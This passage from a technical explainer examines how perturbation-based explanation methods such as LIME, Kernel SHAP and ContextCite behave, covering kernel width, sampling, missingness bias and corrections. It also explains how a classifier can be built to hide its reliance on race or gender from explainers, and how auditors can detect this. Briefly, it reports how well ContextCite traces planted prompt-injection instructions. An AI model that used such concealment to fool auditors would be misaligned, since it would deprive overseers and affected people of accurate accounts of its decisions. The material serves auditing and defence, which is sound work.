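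Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure different effects. The 0.6 is the effect of deleting *a* from the prompt as it stands, and the 0.3 is the average effect of deleting *a* when *b* is also deleted half the time. Someone who wants to know what this answer would have been without *a* needs the 0.6. However, the surrogate that gives 0.6 predicts poorly when more of the prompt is deleted, and for the empty prompt it predicts a probability of −0.5.

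The weights can also change the ranking. If the rule were 0.1 + 0.5*ab* + 0.3*c*, equal weights would rank *c* first, with 0.3 against 0.25 each for *a* and *b*, but single removals would rank it last, with 0.3 against 0.5 each.

LIME's weights fall between these extremes. Suppose that each missing unit multiplies a perturbed input's weight by $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$, where σ is the kernel width. Tan and colleagues proved that fitting with these weights is equivalent to an unweighted fit on samples that keep each unit with probability

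$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

In the meeting prompt, *a* adds 0.6 when *b* is present and nothing otherwise, so its score is 0.6*q* with unlimited samples and no penalty.

| Kernel width σ | Chance of keeping a unit | Score of *a* and of *b* | Score of *c* | Weighted R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
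| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | almost 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | almost 1 |

The score of *c* stays the same because its effect doesn't depend on the other parts. R-squared rises as the kernel narrows because the inputs with significant weight become so similar that a straight line can describe them. The higher R-squared doesn't make the narrow kernel's scores better.

### What LIME's scores converge to

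LIME samples its perturbed inputs at random, so its scores vary from run to run. The noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the values that the scores approach as the number of samples grows, for any model with bounded outputs.

By default, LIME for tables divides each column into four bins with equal numbers of training rows. It counts a column as present when the sampled value falls in the same bin as the real one. With a wide kernel and *B* bins, the score of column *j* tends to

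$$\beta_j = \frac{B}{B-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{column } j \text{ in the same bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\Bigr)$$

This is the model's average output when the column's value falls in the real input's bin, minus its average output when it doesn't. The worked example used the same difference.

A column the model doesn't use gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise, and a small change to the model changes the explanation only slightly. But the scores depend on the real input only through the bins its values fall into, so two loan applicants who share a bin in every column get the same explanation in the limit of many samples, even if the model accepts one and refuses the other.

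The default kernel for tables is also barely local. Garreau and von Luxburg give its width as the square root of 0.75*d* for *d* columns. With their weighting formula, a sampled row that matches none of the applicant's bins still gets a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, compared with 1 for a row that matches them all. Each column has only a one-in-four chance of matching, so most of the weight in the fit goes to rows that have little in common with the applicant.

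A narrower kernel can hide an input that the model uses. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), which studies a simplified version of LIME, gives the example of the model 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, which relies equally on two of its ten inputs. With a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients for those two inputs were 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero but the first was not.

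This happens because, for a linear model, the coefficient depends on the gap between the average value inside the bin and the average outside it. A bin in the middle of the range has lower values on one side and higher values on the other. At certain widths the weights balance the two sides, so the gap is zero. This can happen by accident, but a provider who can choose the width could also search for one that removes an awkward column from the explanation without changing the model. The later paper found that coefficients can cancel in the default implementation too.

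Explanations of text models seem less sensitive to kernel width when the kernel is wide. In experiments with linear models, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that widening the kernel hardly changed the explanations. With a narrow kernel, the theory's predictions became unreliable, possibly because the regularization penalty had begun to affect the results.

### When the samples miss the neighbourhood

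Tan and colleagues traced much of LIME's instability on images to its narrow kernel and random sampling, which together give nearly all samples a negligible weight. For an image with 20 regions and LIME's default kernel width of 0.25, a sample with half of its regions missing gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a sample with one region missing gets about 10⁻⁷. Random sampling produces an image with at most one missing region about twice in 100,000 draws.

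The penalty then affects the coefficients more than the error does. LIME's default for images is a ridge penalty, which adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the error and so pulls the coefficients towards zero. In the meeting prompt, suppose that 1,000 samples are spread evenly over the eight versions, with a kernel width of 0.25 and a ridge penalty of 1 on the three scores. The score of *a* drops from 0.6 to about 0.000008, and R-squared from almost 1 to almost 0. The model and the kernel are the same as in the last row of the table above.

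Tan and colleagues ran LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds and compared the 20 top-scoring regions. At the default kernel width, the overlap (shared regions divided by all regions on either list) was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Two runs that differed only in their seed therefore agreed on about 11 of 20 regions. With 2,048 samples, the surrogate's R-squared was close to zero at kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

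GLIME, a proposed replacement for LIME, builds the weighting into the sampling, so that every sample counts fully. It gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. An upper bound on how many samples are enough has been proven for each method, and LIME's is exponentially larger. LIME may need far fewer samples than its bound, but the measurements also suggest that it needs more than GLIME.

A stable explanation can still be inaccurate. GLIME's binomial version uses the keeping probability *q* from the formula above. At a width of 0.25, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that even one of 400 samples of a 20-region image is missing a region. An explainer that queries the same intact image 400 times will produce very consistent results that reveal nothing about the regions. GLIME's other main version, which adds random noise to the image, was also stable and doesn't have this problem.

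A reported kernel width also means little without the distance measure, because the same width can produce very different fits. The tiny weights come from a distance based on the number of missing regions. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) uses cosine distance with the same default width of 0.25, which gives an image with half of its regions missing a weight of about 0.5.

*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that doesn't require tiny weights. LIME keeps each region with probability one half, so in an image with many regions almost every sample has about half of them missing. If the model rarely recognises the object in such samples, its responses are uniformly low and the surrogate has little variation to fit. The paper's example is a photograph of a hyena that the model recognised with 99.46% confidence.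 With 50 regions, the scores picked out a clear area, but they became small and nearly uniform as the number of regions rose to 200.

Their remedy draws a different keeping rate for each sample, so that lightly and heavily masked images are equally common. On 150 ImageNet photographs, this raised the average R-squared and gave more varied scores, which are easier to read but not necessarily more correct. It is also unclear why the method helped, because it multiplies each weight by a correction factor to offset the uneven sampling. With 200 regions, the factor for an image missing ten of them is about 3 × 10⁻⁴², so images close to the original still contribute almost nothing.

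### Penalties that set scores to zero

The lasso, which ContextCite uses, can hide a real effect. In the meeting prompt with equal weights, a penalty of 0.05 (as scikit-learn defines it) lowers *a* and *b* from 0.3 to 0.1 and *c* from 0.2 to zero. R-squared falls from 0.71 to 0.32. If the explainer then refits the surrogate on the remaining units, as LIME does, *a* and *b* return to 0.3 but *c* stays at zero. A reader could conclude that the Friday habit has no influence, even though it adds 0.2 in every version of the prompt.

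Fitting the surrogate with the lasso, which assumes that only a few sentences matter, can let the explainer use far fewer samples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether language models rely on few sentences by deleting one sentence at a time and counting the deletions that changed the answer's probability by at least a factor of two. The count was usually small, both for news articles averaging 32 sentences and for encyclopedia articles averaging 103. The lasso also needed fewer samples than ordinary regression to reach the same accuracy on deletions not used in the fitting.

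ContextCite's broader test drew new random deletions, predicted each one's effect by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. The method did well on three datasets with two models, and using up to 256 perturbed inputs instead of 32 could improve it further. This test is better evidence than a fit to the training samples, but rank correlation ignores the size of effects, so a surrogate that halved every effect would score just as well.

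The result also depends on the units, and the predictions were less accurate with single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this is because an answer may depend on many individual words, and because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

ContextCite reports ranking the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time overall, but this rate also varies by test. On the small model Phi-3-mini, it ranked the instruction first in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones. On Llama-3-8B, it ranked the instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. The overall rate exceeds 95% because the Llama test is by far the largest.

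### Trees and interaction terms

Adding a term for the product *ab* to the weighted sum lets the surrogate reproduce the meeting rule exactly. The separate scores of *a* and *b* become zero, the pair gets 0.6, and *c* gets 0.2. This is the most informative explanation of the prompt so far, but it no longer gives one number per part.

Interaction terms are difficult to fit because there are so many possible ones. A context with 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 triples. If only a few pairs matter, a sparse fit could in principle find them without a huge number of samples. A surrogate that includes only pairs would still miss an interaction among three sentences.

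Changing the scale of the response can also change the relative scores. On the probability scale with equal weights, *a* scores 1.5 times as much as *c*. If the surrogate predicts log-odds instead, as ContextCite's does, *a* scores 1.52 and *c* scores 1.35, a ratio of only about 1.13. The interaction remains on both scales.

A decision tree can also represent the rule exactly, by testing first whether *a* is present, then *b*, then *c*. Another tree could start with *b* and represent the rule equally well. The two trees make identical predictions, but a reader who takes the first test to be the most important would draw different conclusions from them.

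Sokol and Flach use a photograph of a husky to show why a weighted sum can be misleading. The model gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83% on the full image. LIME gave its two highest scores, about 0.4 and 0.3, to neighbouring regions. The probability was 77% with only the higher-scoring region visible, and rose to 81% when the other was revealed. The score of 0.3 is far too high as a prediction of that 4-point rise, but it could still be a fair average if the second region matters mainly when the first is hidden.

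Sokol and Flach's alternative, LIMEtree, fits a single regression tree to several classes at once. It then replaces the prediction in each leaf, or end point, with the model's actual response to the least-masked image in that leaf. This guarantees a match with the model for only one image per leaf, though Sokol and Flach call it perfect fidelity. The husky photograph has 11 regions, so giving every masked version its own leaf would take 2,048 leaves.

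Evidence on how much interactions matter in language models is mixed. Liu and colleagues removed whole paragraphs from contexts in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and compared the effects with the sum of the effects of removing each sentence separately. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.97, which suggests that sentences within a paragraph mostly act additively. But the facts to be combined are often in different paragraphs, and this comparison doesn't test interactions between paragraphs, so it doesn't settle Liaw and colleagues' objection about interacting pieces of context.

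### Disagreement between explainers

Because these settings matter so much, explainers are likely to disagree about the same model. Patel's age-rounding test on a frozen random forest is an example. An auditor using Kernel SHAP would have reported a clear change in the importance of age in all six conditions, while one using LIME would have reported it in only two.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite's equal weights with Kernel SHAP's weights on language models. Deleting the sentences ContextCite ranked highest lowered the answer's probability more than deleting those Kernel SHAP ranked highest, especially when both methods used few perturbed inputs. This is a good reason to prefer ContextCite for finding influential sentences when perturbed inputs are limited, but it doesn't show that Kernel SHAP's scores are wrong as estimates of Shapley values.

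Liu and colleagues used leave-one-out scores as the standard and measured how well ContextCite and other methods found the sentences with the highest scores. In the meeting prompt, an equal-weight surrogate would give *a* 0.3 even if it were estimated perfectly, while the leave-one-out score is 0.6. Some of the measured disagreement could therefore come from measuring different quantities, and more samples would not remove it.

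In another example, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) mathematically derives the explanations that several methods produce for a small language classifier with a single attention layer. LIME's scores are quite different from gradient-based scores, which measure the response to tiny changes in the input. LIME's scores are close to rescaled attention weights but also depend on the model's last layer. If that layer cancels a word's influence, LIME's scores can reflect this, while the attention weight alone still makes the word look important.

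### What R-squared can and cannot establish

When R-squared is low, the scores can't be reliably added up to predict the model's response when several units are missing. Each score may still be correct as an average effect, and the units may still be important. Suppose a model returns 0.9 when exactly one of *a* and *b* is present and 0.1 otherwise. With equal weights, both units score zero and R-squared is zero, although *a* and *b* completely determine the output. In that case, the poor fit is the only warning that the scores have missed something. A poor fit can also come from the penalty, as in the image experiments, so it is worth refitting with a weaker penalty before attributing the poor fit to the model.

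A high R-squared can be easy to obtain, because a surrogate with as many coefficients as responses can often fit them all exactly, and a narrow kernel leaves little variation to explain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the surrogate on a few held-out perturbed inputs, which guards against overfitting. An auditor can also compare the surrogate's prediction for the real input with the model's actual output. In the meeting prompt, the surrogate predicts 0.75 and the model outputs 0.9. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that in their version of LIME, such a gap generally remains even when the model is linear and there are many samples.

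A surrogate that passes both checks may still not be faithful. The first section describes a model that applies a separate rule to incomplete prompts. Its surrogate passes both checks perfectly but gives all the credit to *c* instead of *a*. More samples, a different kernel or extra interaction terms would not change this.

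## Do ordinary models respond differently to perturbed inputs?

Ordinary models do respond differently to perturbed inputs, sometimes drastically. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) shows a photograph that a standard classifier labelled "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowered this to 0.391. When LIME instead greyed out the background and left the car in view, the probability fell to 0.003. Nobody had built this classifier to respond differently to an explainer, but its training photographs didn't have greyed-out areas.

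### Why removing a unit usually means replacing it

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the whole picture and need a pixel value at every position, so the explainer must fill any region it removes. Black is a popular choice because it seems neutral, but a photograph can also contain a black square. Filling a region with its average colour may change it very little.

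The outline of the filled region can also reveal what was there. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the bird in each of 1,000 photographs. A classifier correctly labelled 92.3% of the originals, 26.4% of the versions with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it filled in grey and 4.4% with it replaced by random noise.

Tables have a similar problem. Replacing a value with its column's average can produce a row that matches nobody, such as a retired applicant aged 41. In text, deleting words may leave an ungrammatical sentence, and replacing them with a placeholder may add a token that never occurs in the text the model normally receives. All of these can be out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike those in the model's training data or in normal use.

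### Where the objection comes from

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) credit Hooker and colleagues with an earlier version of the concern that when performance falls after part of the input is removed, the cause could be the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model there is no ambiguity, because the output changed as a result of the explainer replacing part of the input.

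Their own objection concerns how readers interpret a score. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the explainer replaces the word with a mask token, a special placeholder. The model never saw this token while learning the task, so its response depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. The score compares the model's response to the real word with that arbitrary response, but readers expect the score to reflect what the model learned from data.

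To test how much the choice of replacement matters, researchers removed random words from two text datasets in five ways and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models. Using the mask token or blocking the model's attention to the removed words lowered accuracy the least. Deleting the words lowered it by up to 4.72 percentage points more than the best method, and replacing them with zeros by up to 10.45 points more. Training on inputs with missing words raised accuracy on such inputs by as much as 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between methods, while lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs by only 0.7 points on average. The same words were missing each time, so much of the original loss must have come from how the models handled the gaps.

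In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the image version of this problem "missingness bias". They blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and tracked how the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, changed. The model classified a photograph of a flatworm as a "crossword puzzle", a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. Across the dataset, predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze" and "carton". With a quarter of the image missing, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original object, even when the researchers removed the least important patches first.

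This affected LIME directly. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight replacement colours and found that the top-ranked regions agreed between colours hardly more than random rankings would. When they deleted regions in LIME's order, the prediction changed no faster than when they deleted regions in random order. This second result is weaker evidence against LIME than it seems, because the test also uses black patches. If any black patch can change the prediction, the test can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

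A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so it can skip the missing ones. In the same experiments, a transformer that skipped them mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. But the person running the explainer needs access to the model's internals to make it skip patches.

### Measuring the bias

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's outputs caused by the act of removing units. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on perturbed and on clean inputs:

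$$\text{MissingnessBias}(f) = D_{KL}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D'}[\text{Class}(f(x'))] \;\Big\|\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\text{Class}(f(x))]\Bigr)$$

*D* is the clean data, and *D′* is the same data with units removed at random. Class represents each prediction as a list with a 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, so each average is a list of class frequencies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, compares the two lists by adding up $p'_k \ln(p'_k/p_k)$ over the classes, where $p'_k$ is the perturbed frequency and $p_k$ the clean one. It is zero when the lists match. If a two-class model labels half of the clean scans "tumor" but only a quarter of the perturbed ones, the divergence is 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.5), or about 0.13.

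Because the measure uses totals, it misses changes that cancel out. If ten scans switch from "tumor" to "healthy" and ten others switch the other way, the measure stays at zero. It also counts every shift as bias, even when the shift occurs because the explainer has actually hidden the tumor.

In Sridhar and colleagues' main example, a vision transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". The label stayed the same when only some of the relevant patches were visible, but changed to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still in view. Predictions across the dataset also shifted towards "healthy", even when the masks mostly avoided the centre of the image, where tumours are most likely to be. An explainer that uses such responses could identify irrelevant patches as supporting the diagnosis, because covering them shifts the prediction towards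 "healthy".

### A linear correction

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction, MCal, that adjusts the model's outputs without changing the model. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. MCal replaces the list of logits *z* with *Wz* + *b*, where *W* is a grid of numbers and *b* is a list of offsets. For the four classes in the brain-scan data, *W* and *b* contain 20 numbers in total.

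MCal learns these numbers from pairs of clean and perturbed inputs. It adjusts them to bring the corrected output on the perturbed input as close as possible to the class the model predicted on the clean one. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no inferior local solutions, and in one set of tests every run took five seconds or less. The recommended version fits a separate correction for each share of units removed.

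The tests covered eight medical datasets, with a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B for exam questions and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for tables. The standard replacements were black patches for images, the placeholder "UNKWORDS" for words and column averages for tables. The alternatives were the average colour for images, deletion for words and, again, column averages for tables. "Built-in handling" means blocking attention to the missing parts in the vision transformer and Llama, or using XGBoost's own code for missing values. The figures from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* are averages over different removal rates, and lower figures are better.

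| Data | Standard replacement | Alternative replacement | Built-in handling | Retrained model | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue (BreakHis) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| Exam questions (MedMCQA) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
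| PhysioNet table | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer table | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart-rate table (CTG) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.285 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal reduced the measured bias at least 15-fold on every dataset. Deleting words instead of replacing them with a placeholder barely reduced the bias on one set of exam questions and increased it on the other, so deletion isn't always neutral for newer language models either. Blocking attention to the missing patches also did little to reduce the bias on medical images, whereas Jain and colleagues got much better results by dropping patches from photographs.

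The first two columns use the same replacement for tables, yet they differ by as much as 0.042, so differences of that size are not worth interpreting. MCal's improvements are larger. MCal also beat retraining on seven of the eight datasets, but it had a separate correction for each removal rate, while retraining produced a single model. Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal usually did worse than retraining when it had only one correction for all rates.

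Sridhar and colleagues tested the effect on explanations with the brain scans, using a single correction. After the correction, the regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the model's confidence when everything else was masked. Removing those regions also lowered the confidence less than before. Sridhar and colleagues present this smaller drop as greater robustness, but in the usual deletion test it counts against an explanation. In selected examples, LIME gave less weight to the borders of the scans, where tumours are unlikely. In a separate demonstration with GPT-4o-mini on a medical exam question, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance and "suprapubic" lost some. The new scores look more sensible to a reader with medical knowledge, but that doesn't show that they describe the model better.

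### Does this make the bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the model's outputs, because such a simple correction removes it. The low figures in the table aren't enough to show this. If masking turned the outputs into noise biased towards "healthy", shifting the threshold could restore the original class frequencies without restoring the correct diagnoses.

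Accuracy is better evidence. In the three datasets with accuracy plots, the corrected models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate at every removal rate. Where they were more accurate, the logits must still have contained useful information that the original models' predictions did not reflect.

But a correction can work at the output even if the cause is elsewhere. A network could respond to black patches in its earliest layers and still produce a shift in the logits that is simple enough to undo. Sridhar and colleagues use "superficial" to mean that a linear correction is enough, and they accept that it may not be enough for some kinds of model. Their image tests used one type of transformer on medical images, which vary less than ordinary photographs. Jain and colleagues found their most severe failures in a convolutional network with 1,000 classes, where the full correction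 would need about a million numbers. The finding is still useful for repairing classifiers like those tested, even if the cause is in an earlier layer.

### How a correction can erase a real effect

MCal's training target is the prediction on the clean input, so it treats any departure from that prediction as an error. Sometimes the departure is what the explainer should be measuring. Take an invented classifier that computes

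score = −2 + 4*a* + 0.5*c*

and returns "tumor" when the score is above zero. In a scan with a tumour, *a* is 1 if the tumour is visible and *c* is 1 if a faint secondary sign is visible. Masking either part sets it to 0. In a healthy scan both are always 0. Half of the scans contain a tumour, and the explainer masks each part half the time.

This classifier returns "tumor" exactly when the tumour is visible, so masking reduces the share of scans with that label from a half to a quarter. The bias measure is 0.13, about the same as for the real models in the table, even though the classifier has no strange reaction to masks.

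A scan showing only the faint sign scores −1.5, and a scan showing neither part scores −2. In the training pairs, every scan that scored −1.5 had the label "tumor" when it was clean, so fitting the correction moves −1.5 above zero and leaves −2 below it. The corrected classifier returns "tumor" if either part is visible.

| | Original classifier | Corrected classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Missingness bias | 0.13 | 0.03 |
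| Accuracy on perturbed scans | 75% | 87.5% |
| Label after masking only the tumour | healthy | tumor |
| Attribution of *a* (the tumour) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attribution of *c* (the faint sign) | 0 | 0.5 |

The attributions come from an equal-weight linear surrogate fitted to the predicted label on a tumour scan, with "tumor" counted as 1. Both classifiers give the same labels on all clean scans, and the corrected one scores better on bias and accuracy. But the original classifier depended on the tumour for its label, and the correction hides this by making a minor sign decisive. The corrected classifier's explanation may better describe what information the scan contains, but it is wrong about what the original model relied on.

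The smaller drop after deletion in the real brain-scan test fits this pattern, but it also fits a correction that removed only the artefact. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to mask only the tumour and check whether the corrected model still confidently returns "tumor". Retraining on perturbed inputs with their original labels carries the same risk.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, also warn that arbitrary adjustments can distort the behaviour an explanation is supposed to describe. Their correction, ReCalX, divides all the logits by one number, which depends on how much of the input is missing and is fitted to the true labels. This changes the model's confidence but never the order of the classes. On ResNet-50 with black patches, ReCalX reduced the largest gap between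 confidence and accuracy (measured as a divergence) from 0.418 to 0.013.

Unlike the correction in the invented example, a correction of this kind can't replace one label with another, so it can't fix the error in the brain-scan example by turning "healthy" back into "tumor". It can still change attributions, because the explainer uses the probabilities and ReCalX rescales them by different amounts at different removal rates.

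### Filling the gap with realistic content

Another option is to make the perturbed input look real. A generative inpainting model fills a hole in an image with plausible content based on its surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen added one to LIME in 2019. In their test on bird photographs, the classifier was right for only 8.9% of the images when the bird region was inpainted, a lower share than when it was greyed out or blurred. But when they used the same inpainter to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks there.

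*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) repeats the idea with a newer inpainter, LaMa. In one example, a photograph of a sticking plaster, none of eight fixed replacement rules, including black and several averages, ranked the plaster as the most important region, but the paper's method, LILI, did. The paper then compares LILI with standard LIME and a version of the 2019 method. It measures distance from real images with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a network extracts from two sets of images. It measures agreement between runs on the ten most important regions, where 1 means identical rankings.

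| Method | Distance from real images (lower is better) | Saliency score (lower is better) | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with average colours | 30.5 | −1.625 | 0.889 |
| LIME with the older inpainter | 56.5 | −1.744 | 0.723 |
| LILI | 6.7 | −1.816 | 0.852 |

LILI's images were by far the most realistic, but its explanations were slightly less stable than LIME's and took about 12 seconds each instead of 4.4. Each method's saliency score is its best average over 100 images, and the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between images. The score also rewards an explanation for marking a small rectangle that the classifier can recognise when everything else is cropped away. Such a rectangle is enough for recognition, but the classifier may also have used other parts of the full picture.

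A realistic image can even be a sign that the removal failed. In a photograph of rose hips, the mask left thin traces of the fruit at its edges, and LaMa rebuilt the fruit from them. The picture looked natural and the classifier's confidence stayed high, so an explainer would have assigned the rose hips little importance. Enlarging the mask by eight pixels fixed this, and the confidence dropped sharply. But enlarged masks overlap, so removing one region also removes the edges of its neighbours, and part of the region's score may be due to those edges.

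What an inpainter draws in a removed region also depends on which other regions are missing. A black patch looks the same every time, but an inpainter may draw grass in one perturbed input and part of an animal in the next. The surrogate records the region as "absent" in both cases. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) objects that inpainting adds a second black-box model to the explanation. An unexpected score could then come from the classifier, the inpainter or both, and an auditor would have to inspect the generated images to find out which. Realistic samples still help defend against models built to recognise crude ones.

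Generated content also changes what the score measures. According to *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), some medical studies replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. The score then measures how the model's output differs between diseased and healthy tissue in the same place, which may be what a doctor wants to know. If a black patch replaces the lesion, the score measures the difference between the lesion and something no patient has. The two scores can differ even when the model, the partition and the surrogate are the same, so readers need to know the replacement value to interpret either one.

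## Can a model be built to mislead an explainer, and can an auditor catch it?

A provider can build a model that misleads an explainer, because the explainer fits its surrogate almost entirely to the model's outputs on perturbed inputs. Two models with identical outputs on those inputs get nearly the same explanation, even if their outputs on the real input are very different.

Suppose that a model still scores 0.9 on the intact meeting prompt, as the original model did, but follows the rule 0.1 + 0.7*c* on the seven versions with something missing. The equally weighted surrogate then gives *a* and *b* 0.025 each and *c* 0.725, with an R-squared above 0.99. The original model's attributions were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The intact prompt scores 0.1 more than the new rule predicts, and the fit adds only a quarter of that difference to each coefficient.

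The share shrinks quickly as the number of units grows. With ten units and all 1,024 versions of the input, each coefficient changes by 1/512 of any such difference, so changing the model's response to the real input from 0.9 to 0.1 would move each attribution by less than 0.002.

Kernel SHAP is partly protected because it forces the surrogate to match the model on the real input. In the example, its attributions must add up to 0.8. But this constrains only the total. The Shapley values are 0.033, 0.033 and 0.733, so *c* still gets nearly all the attribution.

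*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a classifier can decide real cases by race or gender while LIME and SHAP usually attribute its decisions to harmless features. Most later research on this technique, called scaffolding, examines how an auditor could detect it and whether a better explainer could recover the true explanation.

### Checking an answer against similar real cases

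Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, treat this as an auditing problem. They assume the auditor can submit inputs and see the model's final decision, such as "high risk", but doesn't know the probability behind it or what kind of model it is. The provider doesn't know which explainer the auditor will use, or when.

A perturbed input describes a person who doesn't exist, so nobody knows the right answer for it. But the auditor can check whether the model's decision is consistent with its decisions for similar real people. In Carmichael and Scheirer's method for this, KNN-CAD (*k*-nearest neighbours conditional anomaly detection), the auditor first collects a set of real inputs, runs the model on all of them and keeps the decisions for reference.

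To score a new input, KNN-CAD finds its nearest neighbours in the reference set, 15 of them in the experiments. It divides them into those that received the same decision as the new input and those that received a different one. It then takes the distance to the farthest neighbour in each group and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

A low score means the decision is unusual for an input of this kind. Suppose the model refuses a loan applicant whose farthest refused neighbour is at distance 2 and farthest accepted neighbour at distance 6. The score is 6/8, or 0.75. If the model had accepted the same applicant, the distances would swap and the score would be 0.25. An empty group counts as infinitely far away, so the score is 1 when all 15 neighbours received the same decision as the applicant and 0 when none did.

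The formula does not depend on how many neighbours are in each group, so one refused neighbour at distance 2 and 14 accepted ones, the farthest at distance 6, would also make a refusal look fairly normal. In tests on one dataset, however, the method separated concealing models from others about as well when it used the nearest or average distance instead of the farthest.

### Comparing real and perturbed inputs

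A single low score proves little, because real people sometimes get unusual decisions too. CAD-Detect, the second part of the defence, therefore compares two sets of scores. The auditor puts 90% of the real inputs in the reference set and holds back the rest. KNN-CAD then scores the held-back inputs and the perturbed inputs that the explainer generates around them.

CAD-Detect plots the scores on real inputs and the scores on perturbed inputs as two cumulative curves, which show the share of scores below each value. It then subtracts the area under the real curve from the area under the perturbed one. For scores between 0 and 1, this difference equals the average score on real inputs minus the average on perturbed inputs. If the difference reaches a chosen threshold, CAD-Detect reports concealment.

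Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on three datasets that researchers often use to study discrimination. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the model predicts whether they are at high risk of reoffending. German Credit describes loan applicants. Communities and Crime describes US communities, and the outcome to predict is violent crime. The biased model based its decisions on race in COMPAS, gender in German Credit, and the white share of the population in Communities and Crime.

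For comparison, they also ran each biased model without concealment. The concealing versions directed the explainer towards one or two harmless columns, called decoys. Where the table has two figures, the first is for one decoy and the second is for two.

| Dataset | LIME gap, open model | LIME gap, concealing model | SHAP gap, open model | SHAP gap, concealing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
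| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

With SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught every concealing model without a false alarm, but with LIME only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 did. LIME's perturbed inputs are less realistic, so even a model that conceals nothing gives different outputs for them than for nearby real inputs.

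The result for SHAP is encouraging, but the one for LIME is fragile. Over ten runs, the gap for the open COMPAS model and the gaps for the concealing Communities and Crime models each had a standard deviation of 0.01, which is as large as the range of thresholds that worked. Carmichael and Scheirer found this range after seeing which models were concealing something, but an auditor with a new dataset would have to choose a threshold without that knowledge. For each explainer, the perfect record is based on five concealing models and three open ones.

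The gap can't prove that anyone intended to mislead, either. A model with missingness bias may also make decisions on perturbed inputs that don't fit those inputs' real neighbours, even though nobody designed it to. An alarm from CAD-Detect is therefore a reason to investigate, but a provider could reasonably reply that the model handles unfamiliar inputs badly.

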